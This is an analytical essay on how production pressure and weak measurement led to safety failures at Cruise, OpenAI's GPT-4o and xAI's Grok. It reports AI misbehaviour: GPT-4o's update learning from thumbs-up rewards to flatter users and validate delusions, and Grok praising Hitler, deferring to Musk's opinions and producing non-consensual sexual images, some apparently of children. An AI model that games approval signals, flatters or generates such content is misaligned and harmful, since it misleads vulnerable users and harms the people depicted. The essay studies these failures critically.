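The evidence about Cruise's behaviour after the crash is much better. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer wrote in the company's emergency chat channel that the car had moved after the collision. Executives discussed the dragging at meetings from 6:00. More than 100 employees knew before Cruise briefed any regulator, according to Quinn Emanuel.

Cruise's plan was to play a 45-second video that included the dragging and wait for questions. It went badly:

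- **National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), 10:30 a.m.** In their preparatory notes, staff called the movement the "biggest issue candidly". The engineer's home internet connection kept failing during the meeting, and two participants recalled that he paused the video after the first impact and never resumed it. Nobody mentioned the dragging. Cruise sent the full video that afternoon.
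- **California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), 11:30 a.m.** The DMV says the video ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise staff present said they had played all of it, though the connection was poor, but one agreed with the DMV. An examination of the engineer's computer did not settle the matter.
- **San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments, 3:30 p.m.** The video played properly, and officials asked about the dragging.

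Technical trouble can't explain why Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. NHTSA requires companies to describe what happened after a crash as well as before it. Cruise left those two reports largely to a paralegal. The third report included the dragging, after GM pressed for it. Cruise's press staff also kept telling journalists that the car had stopped immediately, hours after senior members of their team knew that it hadn't.

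Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgment, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Early news stories had wrongly blamed the Cruise car for the first collision, and executives focused so much on correcting this that they neglected other matters. "We are under siege," one vice-president wrote. The pressure came from bad publicity rather than a deadline.

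Structural secrecy explains part of the failure. Cruise's chief legal officer said he didn't know about the dragging when he went into the DMV meeting. But the information had spread much more widely at Cruise than the engineers' doubts had at NASA before Columbia was lost, and at least some of the staff who briefed regulators knew. No one at Cruise was responsible for making sure that regulators knew too.

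The law firm Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had meant to deceive its regulators. It argued that a company trying to hide the dragging would hardly have sent the full video to NHTSA the same day. That argument is good for the video but weaker for the written reports. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. This admission should count for more than the firm's finding, because the firm was working for Cruise and GM and had not interviewed any regulators.

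At a meeting soon after noon that day, engineering and safety staff asked whether Cruise should ground its cars until it had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that the evidence did not justify grounding them, given the cars' overall record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", meaning a very rare event. But the cars had driven only about five million miles, too few to support much confidence. By the same arithmetic as for the shuttle, even a record with no deaths over that distance would rule out only a death rate above about 60 per 100 million miles, and the American average is a little over one.

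### The penalties and the end of the service

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, and Cruise soon stopped driverless operations everywhere. Vogt resigned in November. In December the company cut 24% of its staff, and eleven employees connected with the briefings left.

Cruise's fines and settlements came to about $2.1 million, a small sum compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on the company. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise had offered $75,000 to settle allegations of a cover-up that could have brought a fine of $1.5 million. The California Public Utilities Commission eventually settled for $112,500. NHTSA imposed a penalty of $1.5 million over the incomplete crash reports, and the agreement with prosecutors added $500,000. A company that weighed only fines against profits would have had little reason to be candid, but losing a permit could close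 the business.

GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service in December 2024. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the crash was probably not the only reason. But Cruise had spent most of the previous year rebuilding its operations while Waymo expanded.

### Waymo in the same market

Waymo is a useful test of whether competition made these failures likely, because it ran driverless taxis in San Francisco alongside Cruise. In August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission gave both companies permission on the same day to charge for rides at all hours. Three years later, Waymo was providing more than half a million rides a week. According to Waymo's own analysis, which Fortune reported in November 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 than comparable human drivers would have had.

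Waymo chose the method and the human benchmark, so the exact percentage deserves some caution. Still, the difference is large, and the mileage is more than 50 times what Cruise had driven by the time of its crash. The figure is good evidence about ordinary collisions but weak evidence about rare ones. If a sequence like the one in San Francisco happens once in every 100 million miles, Cruise would have had about a 5% chance of encountering one in five million miles, and Waymo about a 93% chance in 270 million. Cruise may have been unlucky, and an average injury rate does not show how Waymo's cars would behave with a person trapped underneath.

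Waymo has had failures too. On 11 November 2026 California barred its driverless cars from freeways, after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. This went further than California's order, whereas Cruise's executives had declined to ground their fleet the day after a serious injury. But Waymo acted only after a regulator stepped in, and it could keep its main business running on city streets.

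Waymo had more time than its rivals. It began as a Google project in 2009, four years before Cruise was founded and six years before Uber set up its self-driving division. It also discovered the problem of inattentive drivers five years before the crash in Tempe, and without a death. John Krafcik, then its chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that Google had let employees try a partly automated car in 2013 and filmed some of them dozing or putting on make-up. Google stopped planning to rely on a driver to take over and concentrated on cars that would not need one. Waymo still used safety drivers in tests, as Uber did.

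By early 2018 Uber was far behind Waymo. *The New York Times* reported that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between operator interventions, while Waymo's cars in California averaged nearly 5,600. The companies may have counted interventions differently, but that would not explain such a large gap.

This history weakens the claim that competition alone caused the failures at Uber and Cruise. It doesn't rule out production pressure as a cause, because companies in the same market can be under different amounts of it. Waymo was ahead and had a very rich parent company, so it may have had less reason to hurry. Its better record would then be what the pressure explanation predicts.

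Separating the effects of Waymo's culture from those of its head start would require evidence from inside the company. Investigators learned about Uber's unwatched recordings and Cruise's chat messages because serious crashes gave them access to company files. No comparable inquiry into Waymo has been published, so outsiders can't tell whether its engineers warned about construction zones before the cars went onto freeways, or what their managers replied.

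## GPT-4o: a one-week safety test and a flattering update

In May 2024 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released GPT-4o, an AI model that could handle text, images and sound. Some of its staff later said the company had squeezed an important set of safety tests into one week to meet the launch date. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model, then withdrew the update within days because it made the model too flattering. There is good evidence that OpenAI rushed the launch but little that it rushed the update, which failed mainly because OpenAI had no test for flattery. Critics often blame haste for both episodes.

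No official investigator has reported on either episode. The evidence comes from a newspaper's anonymous sources, OpenAI's post-mortems and a growing number of lawsuits.

### What OpenAI checks before a release

The checks in this table come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its main post-mortem on the flattering update. The last column adds what tends to make each check slow.

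| Check | What happens | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | The model answers fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding | Mostly computing, so often only hours |
| Spot checks | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Staff attention |
| Safety evaluations | The model responds to malicious requests and to questions about suicide or health | Mostly computing, plus review of doubtful answers |
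| Frontier-risk tests | Testers check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons | Finding and scheduling specialists |
| Red teaming | People inside and outside the company try to provoke harmful behaviour | The search has no natural end |
| A/B tests | A few users get the new model, and the company compares their ratings and usage with other users' | Some effects on users take weeks or months to appear |

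OpenAI reserves frontier-risk tests and red teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new features.

A tight schedule affects some of these checks much more than others. With enough computers, a company can run 10,000 fixed questions overnight, but extra computers don't speed up a biologist's work, and red teamers will usually find less in a week than in two months. Reviewers also need time to interpret the results. If a worrying answer turns up on the sixth day of a seven-day test, they have one day to decide whether it was a fluke.

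Developers also cannot run the most informative tests until the model is finished, because the last stages of training can change its behaviour. As in ordinary software, earlier delays then leave less time for testing.

### One week in May 2024

In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date for GPT-4o and that testers compressed their evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. The tests were part of OpenAI's new safety framework, its published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. GPT-4o was the company's first big chance to apply these rules.

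Three people told the newspaper that members of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry. They spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. One complained that OpenAI had planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch", and said, "We basically failed at the process."

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the team that ran the tests, also speaking anonymously, said that a week had been enough to complete them. He admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was "just not the best way to do it". OpenAI said it would allow more time in future.

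The same team member described preparations that make the one-week test look less careless. His team had rehearsed the tests beforehand and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April he and the company's leaders had also agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

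The fallback was a good idea because a bad result wouldn't delay the launch, which removed much of the commercial reason to ignore one. But it could help only if a bad result appeared and someone recognized it within a week. The team had warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the company's leaders, that the group would have little time to analyse them. A company can hire more evaluators, but money is much less help to a small group of reviewers who have to think about what the evaluators found.

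The rushed week was also only part of the testing. According to the system card (the report on safety tests) that OpenAI published in August 2024, more than 100 outside red teamers began testing versions of the model in early March. The company rated GPT-4o's risk as medium for persuasion and low for cyberattacks, biological threats and acting autonomously, and even the employees who objected had expected the model to pass.

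The production pressure is well established, partly by OpenAI's own admission, but nobody has identified a catastrophic capability that the short test missed. The employees objected mainly to the precedent. OpenAI had just promised the White House rigorous testing, and many of them were dismayed that the company treated the new procedure as an afterthought. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on long-term risks, resigned days after the launch and said publicly that safety had lost out to products.

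### How an update learned to flatter

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it should not. OpenAI found that the update it finished releasing on 25 April 2025 flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. It makes them roughly as follows:

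1. Engineers start with a base model that has already learned from a large body of data.
2. They train it to imitate good answers, which people or other models have written.
3. They give it prompts, score its replies using several reward signals, and adjust it so that high-scoring replies become more likely. This step is called reinforcement learning.
4. They test many small changes to this training separately, combine the promising ones in a single model, and test that model before release.

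The reward signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how changes that look harmless separately can cause this. Suppose the main signal gives a frank reply 8 points and a flattering one 5, while users' ratings give them 4 and 9. At first, only the main signal counts. Two teams then each propose moving 20% of the weight to users' ratings. With either change alone, the frank reply still wins by 7.2 to 5.8. With both, users' ratings have 40% of the weight and the flattering reply wins by 6.6 to 6.4. Training will now make the model more flattering, although each team tested its own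 change and saw no such problem.

The update combined several changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and fresher data, and OpenAI thinks each may have contributed to the flattery. Perrow's theory of complex systems predicts this kind of accident.

OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment. Its account doesn't include a direct test, which would be to retrain the model without the thumbs-up signal and see whether the flattery disappeared. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said only that it focused too much on short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in a blog entry also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, called the first explanation "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good report on a service outage. The second account deserves more trust, mainly because it includes facts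 that embarrass OpenAI.

### Why the release went ahead

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. However, the offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Managers gave these results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

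The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it counted thumbs-up clicks among its measures of success, and the model had learned partly from such clicks. A model that had learned to flatter people would be expected to do well on it. The test could measure whether users liked the responses, but not whether the responses were good for them.

Averages can also hide rare harms. Suppose an update slightly pleases most people but seriously harms one user in 10,000. An A/B test with 20,000 people would include about two of those users, and their experience would barely affect the average. Among 500 million weekly users, the update would seriously harm about 50,000.

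Like Roger Boisjoly before the Challenger launch, the testers couldn't put a number on their worry. But Boisjoly had named the danger and argued against launching, whereas nobody explicitly raised sycophancy during the hands-on tests of GPT-4o. OpenAI staff had been discussing that risk for some time, but some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style, so it would be unfair to say that managers overruled a clear warning.

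Such worries also carried little weight under OpenAI's rules. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI was developing tests for false statements and deception, but used them mainly to track its progress. So even if a test for flattery had existed, a poor score might not have stopped the update.

The company watched early use of the update over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Boeing responded more slowly after the first 737 MAX crash, working on its software for months while the planes kept flying, although withdrawing a chatbot update is much cheaper than grounding a fleet.

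That speed also suggests the fault was easy to notice. If it was obvious after a weekend of public use, a few hundred outsiders would probably have spotted it in a trial, provided someone had asked them to report anything odd.

OpenAI promised to run such trials with volunteers for some updates. It also said it would test for sycophancy before releases and announce even minor updates along with their known limitations. Its most important promise was to let problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty block a release, even when the only evidence is someone's judgement and the A/B test looks good. This rule would have helped in April, but it will also delay some good updates, because testers will sometimes be wrong.

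### Rushed tests and missing tests

More time or more testers can make up for a rushed test, but they do little good when no test covers the fault.

OpenAI rushed the safety tests before GPT-4o's launch, but for the April 2025 update it had no test for sycophancy. Another month of the same offline evaluations and A/B tests would probably have produced the same good scores, while a simple sycophancy test might have caught the problem in an afternoon.

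Pressure might still explain why the test was missing. OpenAI's published principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy. The company also had researchers studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the pre-release checks. A company that ships a major update every two or three months can easily keep postponing a test that no rule requires. Production pressure works in much the same way in Vaughan's account of Challenger.

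OpenAI gave a different reason, which is also plausible. It said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. Neither explanation is supported by a document, such as a request for a sycophancy test that a manager turned down for lack of time.

### What the lawsuits allege

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege the chatbot helped him plan his death and discouraged him from leaving a sign his family might have noticed. In its answer to the court that November, OpenAI denied responsibility. It said he had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

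The flattering update can't have caused his death, because he died about two weeks before OpenAI released it. His family's case, like several others, has to rest on how GPT-4o behaved in general. For example, the parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died in July 2025, blame ChatGPT's upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). OpenAI had withdrawn the April update almost three months before Shamblin died.

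Some evidence suggests that sycophancy outlasted the update. Allan Brooks, who is also suing OpenAI, spent three weeks in May 2025 talking to ChatGPT about a supposed mathematical breakthrough, which it told him was real. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later examined the logs. By his count, the chatbot agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. This is only one user's conversation, and Adler studied it because it had gone badly, but it fits the idea that the update exaggerated a tendency the model already had.

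The Florida Attorney General's Office has made the most direct claim about haste. Its *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI learned in early 2024 of Google's plans to release a new model and moved GPT-4o's launch to the day before Google's release. It says that this made proper testing impossible, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally overruled safety staff who demanded more time.

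OpenAI did announce GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference, but the timing alone doesn't show that OpenAI moved the date. Florida cites no source for its claims about the date or Altman, and says that everything in its complaint apart from the defendants' public statements rests on "information and belief". Its account of the one-week test relies on reporting by *The Washington Post*. It quotes a preparedness team member's admission that the timing was squeezed, but leaves out the same person's statement that a week was enough. It also leaves out the fallback plan.

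Florida also has to connect the short testing period to the harm. OpenAI compressed its tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, into one week. More time for those tests might not have revealed how the model responds to a distressed teenager over several months.

The plaintiffs have a better argument. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Testers have to hold long conversations to find a defect like that, and a tight schedule could easily leave them no time to do so. If OpenAI's files show that someone proposed such a test in the spring of 2024 and dropped it to keep the launch date, the case for production pressure as a cause would be very strong. Nobody has published such evidence.

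Florida also alleges that OpenAI deliberately designed ChatGPT to agree with people so that they would talk for longer, supply more data and buy subscriptions. OpenAI quickly withdrew the April update, which suggests it did not want that much flattery. But it chose to train the model on users' approval, and it had commercial reasons to do so. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, so many people complained that it soon brought the old one back for paying customers.

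### Where the cases stand

The lawsuits are still at an early stage. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve of them in San Francisco (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The Raine case is among them. The motion to combine the cases discussed eight, five of which allege wrongful death (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). In August the judge was still approving the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

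Florida filed its suit in June 2026, and OpenAI moved it to federal court. A federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). Later that month the state asked for an order barring OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without outside guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

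*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states sued OpenAI in October. They accuse the company of falsely claiming that its products were safe and of rushing from one release to the next without enough testing. The states coordinated the suits, and large passages are identical, so the eight complaints are not independent pieces of evidence.

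One of OpenAI's defences in three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University is that ChatGPT isn't a product, and so can't be a defective one (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If courts accept this, much of the argument here would be irrelevant, because they could dismiss the product liability claims without examining how OpenAI tested GPT-4o.

### Reports of pressure in 2025

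The promise of more time after GPT-4o's launch does not seem to have lasted. In April 2025, two weeks before the flattering update, the *Financial Times* cited eight people familiar with the process in reporting that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, when they had once had months. One tester recalled that testers had found some of the dangerous capabilities of GPT-4, an earlier model, only two months into testing.

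OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can make up for some of the lost weeks, especially in offline evaluations, but it is a less convincing substitute for the slow search that the GPT-4 tester described.

The report is strong evidence that OpenAI was generally rushing in the month of the flattering update, but it isn't evidence about the update itself. The people quoted were talking about tests for dangerous capabilities in new models, and nobody has reported a deadline for the April release.

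In December 2025, a few weeks after Google released a strong new model, Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red". He told staff in a memo to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and to delay other projects, such as advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that some employees had asked for more time and that executives had overruled them. OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, said that the model had been in development for many months and that the code red was not the reason for releasing it that week.

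The employees reportedly wanted the time to improve the model, which does not imply that it was unsafe. No known defect in GPT-5.2 has been traced to the decision. Still, the decision is one of the clearest cases of a competitor's launch changing OpenAI's priorities, and it gives some support to Florida's unsourced claim that the same thing happened in 2024.

### How pressure affects what a company measures

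Poor measurement explains the fault in the April update better than deadline pressure does. With the right test, OpenAI could have caught the fault without moving the release date, and delaying the release without changing the tests would probably not have helped. OpenAI has an interest in this explanation, since a gap in its tests sounds more forgivable than a rush to beat Google. But its account fits the known facts, and nobody has produced a document that contradicts it.

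The two explanations partly overlap, because a company in a hurry tends to rely on whatever it can measure quickly. Thumbs-up clicks arrive within hours, but it may take months to learn whether a chatbot has left someone lonelier or more deluded, and a team with a release every few weeks can't wait that long. Deadline pressure can therefore lead to a flattering model even if every tester finishes on time.

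In his code red memo, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to *The Wall Street Journal*. Such signals can be useful, and by then OpenAI had promised to test for sycophancy before each release. But Altman was asking for faster progress on the kind of measure that had misled the company eight months earlier. This made the sycophancy tests more important and gave staff less time to run them.

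## Grok: a chatbot with few checks before release

Elon Musk set up the AI company xAI in 2023 to compete with OpenAI and other leading developers. Its chatbot, Grok, also replies publicly to users on X, the social network Musk owns. Fortune (2025) reported in February that Grok had fewer guardrails than some competitors and offered an "Unhinged Mode". Musk openly wanted fewer restrictions, whereas Boeing's chief executive had insisted that safety always came first. The case therefore helps to show the effect company culture can have without deadline pressure.

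With Grok, it also matters more than in the earlier cases whether harmful behaviour is a defect the company did not want or a deliberate product choice that other people condemn. Testing helps with defects but does little about deliberate choices, because managers don't want to fix behaviour they asked for.

### Sixteen hours in July 2025

A company can rewrite a chatbot's system prompt, its standing instructions, in minutes without retraining the model. xAI had already had trouble with Grok's in May 2025, when the chatbot began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company said someone had circumvented its review process to make an unauthorized change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It promised to publish its prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set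 up a round-the-clock monitoring team, Cheddar reported.

Two months later Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) sets out xAI's explanation:

1. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some of the code behind Grok's replies on X. The update unexpectedly brought back old instructions that the company no longer meant to use.
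2. Three of the old lines caused the trouble. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and be engaging.
3. In threads that contained hateful posts, Grok now gave matching them priority over responding responsibly.
4. Staff noticed the next morning. The update had been live for 16 hours when xAI disabled the chatbot.

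Grok kept posting until 3 p.m., sixteen hours after the problem began at 11 p.m. and at least three hours after staff had noticed it. That was a slow response for a company that had recently promised constant monitoring.

xAI identified the three lines by experimenting with the instructions and watching how the replies changed. A similar experiment before the update would probably have caught the fault. Computers could have tried the altered Grok on hundreds of hateful threads in minutes. Someone who read the full set of instructions before the update went live might also have questioned those lines. After the promises in May, either the review did not cover this code or a reviewer let the lines through.

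The old code may not fully explain the incident. In June, Musk had asked users for facts that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", according to Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that shortly before the incident, xAI deliberately told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect views if it could substantiate them. On 5 July, two days before the faulty update, Grok was already repeating an antisemitic trope about Jewish people running Hollywood. Still, that post was much less extreme than praise for Hitler, and xAI's experiments are the most direct evidence of what caused the escalation.

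The praise for Hitler was a defect. xAI apologized for it, and there is no sign that anyone there wanted it. xAI did choose, however, to let Grok be politically incorrect. It removed that permission from the instructions for Grok 3, the model in use at the time, but gave Grok 4 a similar one, according to The Decoder. An analysis by *The New York Times*, also reported by The Decoder, found that by 11 July xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions tested.

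### Grok 4 without a system card

Musk unveiled Grok 4 late on 9 July, the day after xAI disabled the chatbot, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). xAI published no system card with it. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) pointed out that the company had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about its models' capabilities and risk assessments.

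Researchers at competing companies objected publicly. Boaz Barak, who worked on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the missing safety report "reckless" and said that rivals "at least do something, anything" to assess safety before release and document the results. Both researchers' employers had imperfect records themselves. TechCrunch's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers decry ‘reckless’ safety culture at Elon Musk’s xAI* noted that OpenAI had published no safety report for GPT-4.1 and that Google had taken months to publish one for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

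Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. If so, Marks was wrong to suggest that xAI did nothing, but xAI had not released the results, so outsiders couldn't judge the tests.

xAI published its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) six weeks later. In it, the company admitted that earlier versions of Grok would help with serious crimes, and reported that Grok 4 refused almost all such requests. These results are for the versions on sale in August, so they don't show what xAI had tested by 9 July. The company also published a safety policy that August and, according to Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, soon broke it by releasing a coding model.

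Meanwhile, users had found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions about contentious subjects. According to xAI, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions of its own, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said. Testing the model on a few dozen political questions before the launch would probably have exposed this defect.

The missing card is evidence of how little weight xAI gave to outside scrutiny, but it was a decision about what to publish rather than a defect in the system. An earlier card would not have prevented the posts about Hitler, because they came from an older model and none of the tests in the August card measured whether Grok would echo hateful posts in a thread.

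### Sexualized images of real people

In December 2025 xAI built Grok's image-editing tools into X, so anyone with an account could ask it to alter a photograph. Users asked it to undress real women, and it often did. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images between 29 December and 8 January, or roughly three per second, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children (cited in Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, *Washington Post* investigation, February 2026).

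X's existing filters were poorly suited to detecting child sexual abuse material generated by Grok. They typically compared uploads with a database of known illegal images, and a newly generated image has no match there.

X first blamed users, saying in early January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it (Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026)). It then limited image generation to paying customers. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, X said in mid-January that it had stopped Grok from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis, but only in places where such images are illegal.

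These safeguards came late and were incomplete. An X post about Grok undressing women had received more than 27 million views the previous June. After the January announcement, *The Washington Post* found that Americans could still make such images in the separate Grok app. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website in June 2026.

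Grok's sexual content involving fictional adults was plainly a product choice, since xAI marketed a "spicy mode" and Musk defended "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans". The sexualized images of children, however, were a defect. In November 2025, weeks before the scandal, xAI had described filters meant to reject requests for child sexual abuse material, and no published document suggests that anyone at the company wanted Grok to produce it.

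Grok's undressing of real adults is harder to classify. A worker on the image generator told *The Washington Post* that requests to undress people had been common since the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. Virginia's attorney general, who has sued Musk's companies, quotes system prompts that xAI published. In them, the company told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "girl" did not necessarily mean a child.

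Until January 2026, the lack of limits appears to have been a product choice, or at least a risk that managers knowingly accepted. The company has since said that explicit images of real people made without their consent have "no place on X or in Grok", according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). Grok still produces such images, and by that standard they are defects.

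### Regulators and courts

Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok in January 2026. Almost a year later, the main investigations are unfinished:

- In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January. On 14 October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, and it has not yet issued a provisional decision, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.
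- The European Commission began investigating X in January and had not reached a decision by early December. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect that same week.
- French authorities searched X's Paris offices on 3 February, according to Branch (2026), in *The Trump Administration’s Grok Dilemma*.
- Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature".

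The company, which has renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, told the two states in reply that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics, and that people who try to make illegal images should be prosecuted. It has sued at least three users. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, wants the High Court to order permanent safeguards instead (Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). Users' responsibility for their requests does not explain why Grok produced such images so readily.

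European law also requires X to assess the risks of its service. Suzanne Vergnolle examined its three annual reports and found that none assessed Grok, although X had integrated the chatbot into the network. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" (Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*).

### The safety staff

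For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, two sources told *The Washington Post*, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens in similar roles. The team worked to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, so its size doesn't include everyone who worked on safety. A small group of senior leaders handled product safety and the model's behaviour. Three of them announced they were leaving in early December, the month the image tools arrived on X.

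The newspaper's sources also said that safety staff at X had repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. The staff had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact. This difficulty is a simple form of structural secrecy, but it does not excuse managers who received the warnings directly.

Futurism's *Safety Last* reports that two other former employees spoke anonymously to *The Verge*. One said that safety was a "dead org" at xAI, and the other said that Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he equated safety with censorship. Their phrase "zero safety whatsoever" is an exaggeration, since xAI has documented filters and tests. Devin Kim, a former engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that xAI fired him in September 2025 before he could give its leaders a presentation on safety (Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer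 Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026)). No court has ruled on his claim.

Musk and xAI did not answer *The Washington Post*'s detailed questions. Musk had said earlier that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, that it would refuse to produce anything illegal, and that the company fixed any failure immediately. In reply to the criticism in *The Verge*, he said that safety was everyone's job (MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026)). That has some merit, since a small separate department can't make a product safe if everyone else ignores it. But at Cruise, many people knew about a problem and none of them was responsible for acting on it.

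### Lack of time or lack of will

xAI's staff were certainly under pressure. Siddiqui and colleagues report that the company advised some of them not to take holidays in the late spring or early summer of 2025, and that they regularly worked nights and weekends. Grok was far behind ChatGPT in the app rankings. Musk promoted a measure called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to the chatbot. In February 2026 he told employees that "what matters is velocity and acceleration", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026).

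However, this was mostly pressure to win users, and nobody has identified a deadline that forced xAI to leave out a safeguard. Changes to its rules suggest that it loosened limits on purpose. At first, xAI told several teams to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025 it had changed that policy, and one worker said that labelling AI-made nude images for the image generator was now allowed.

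The timing in January also suggests that a lack of time was not the main obstacle. X announced its block on editing real people into revealing clothes about two weeks after the flood of images began, and more than six months after the widely viewed post about undressing. The block worked poorly, so a reliable one may take much longer to build. But xAI could have kept image editing off X until it had one, which would have required no engineering.

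xAI might have had fewer users if it had held the tool back. Average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same part of December. The scandal therefore did not immediately hurt xAI in the market, though the increase doesn't prove that anyone planned it.

Most of xAI's large rivals faced the same competition and still placed strict limits on editing pictures of real people, so competition alone is a poor explanation. But the comparison has the same weakness as the one between Uber and Waymo, because xAI was further behind and had more to gain from taking risks.

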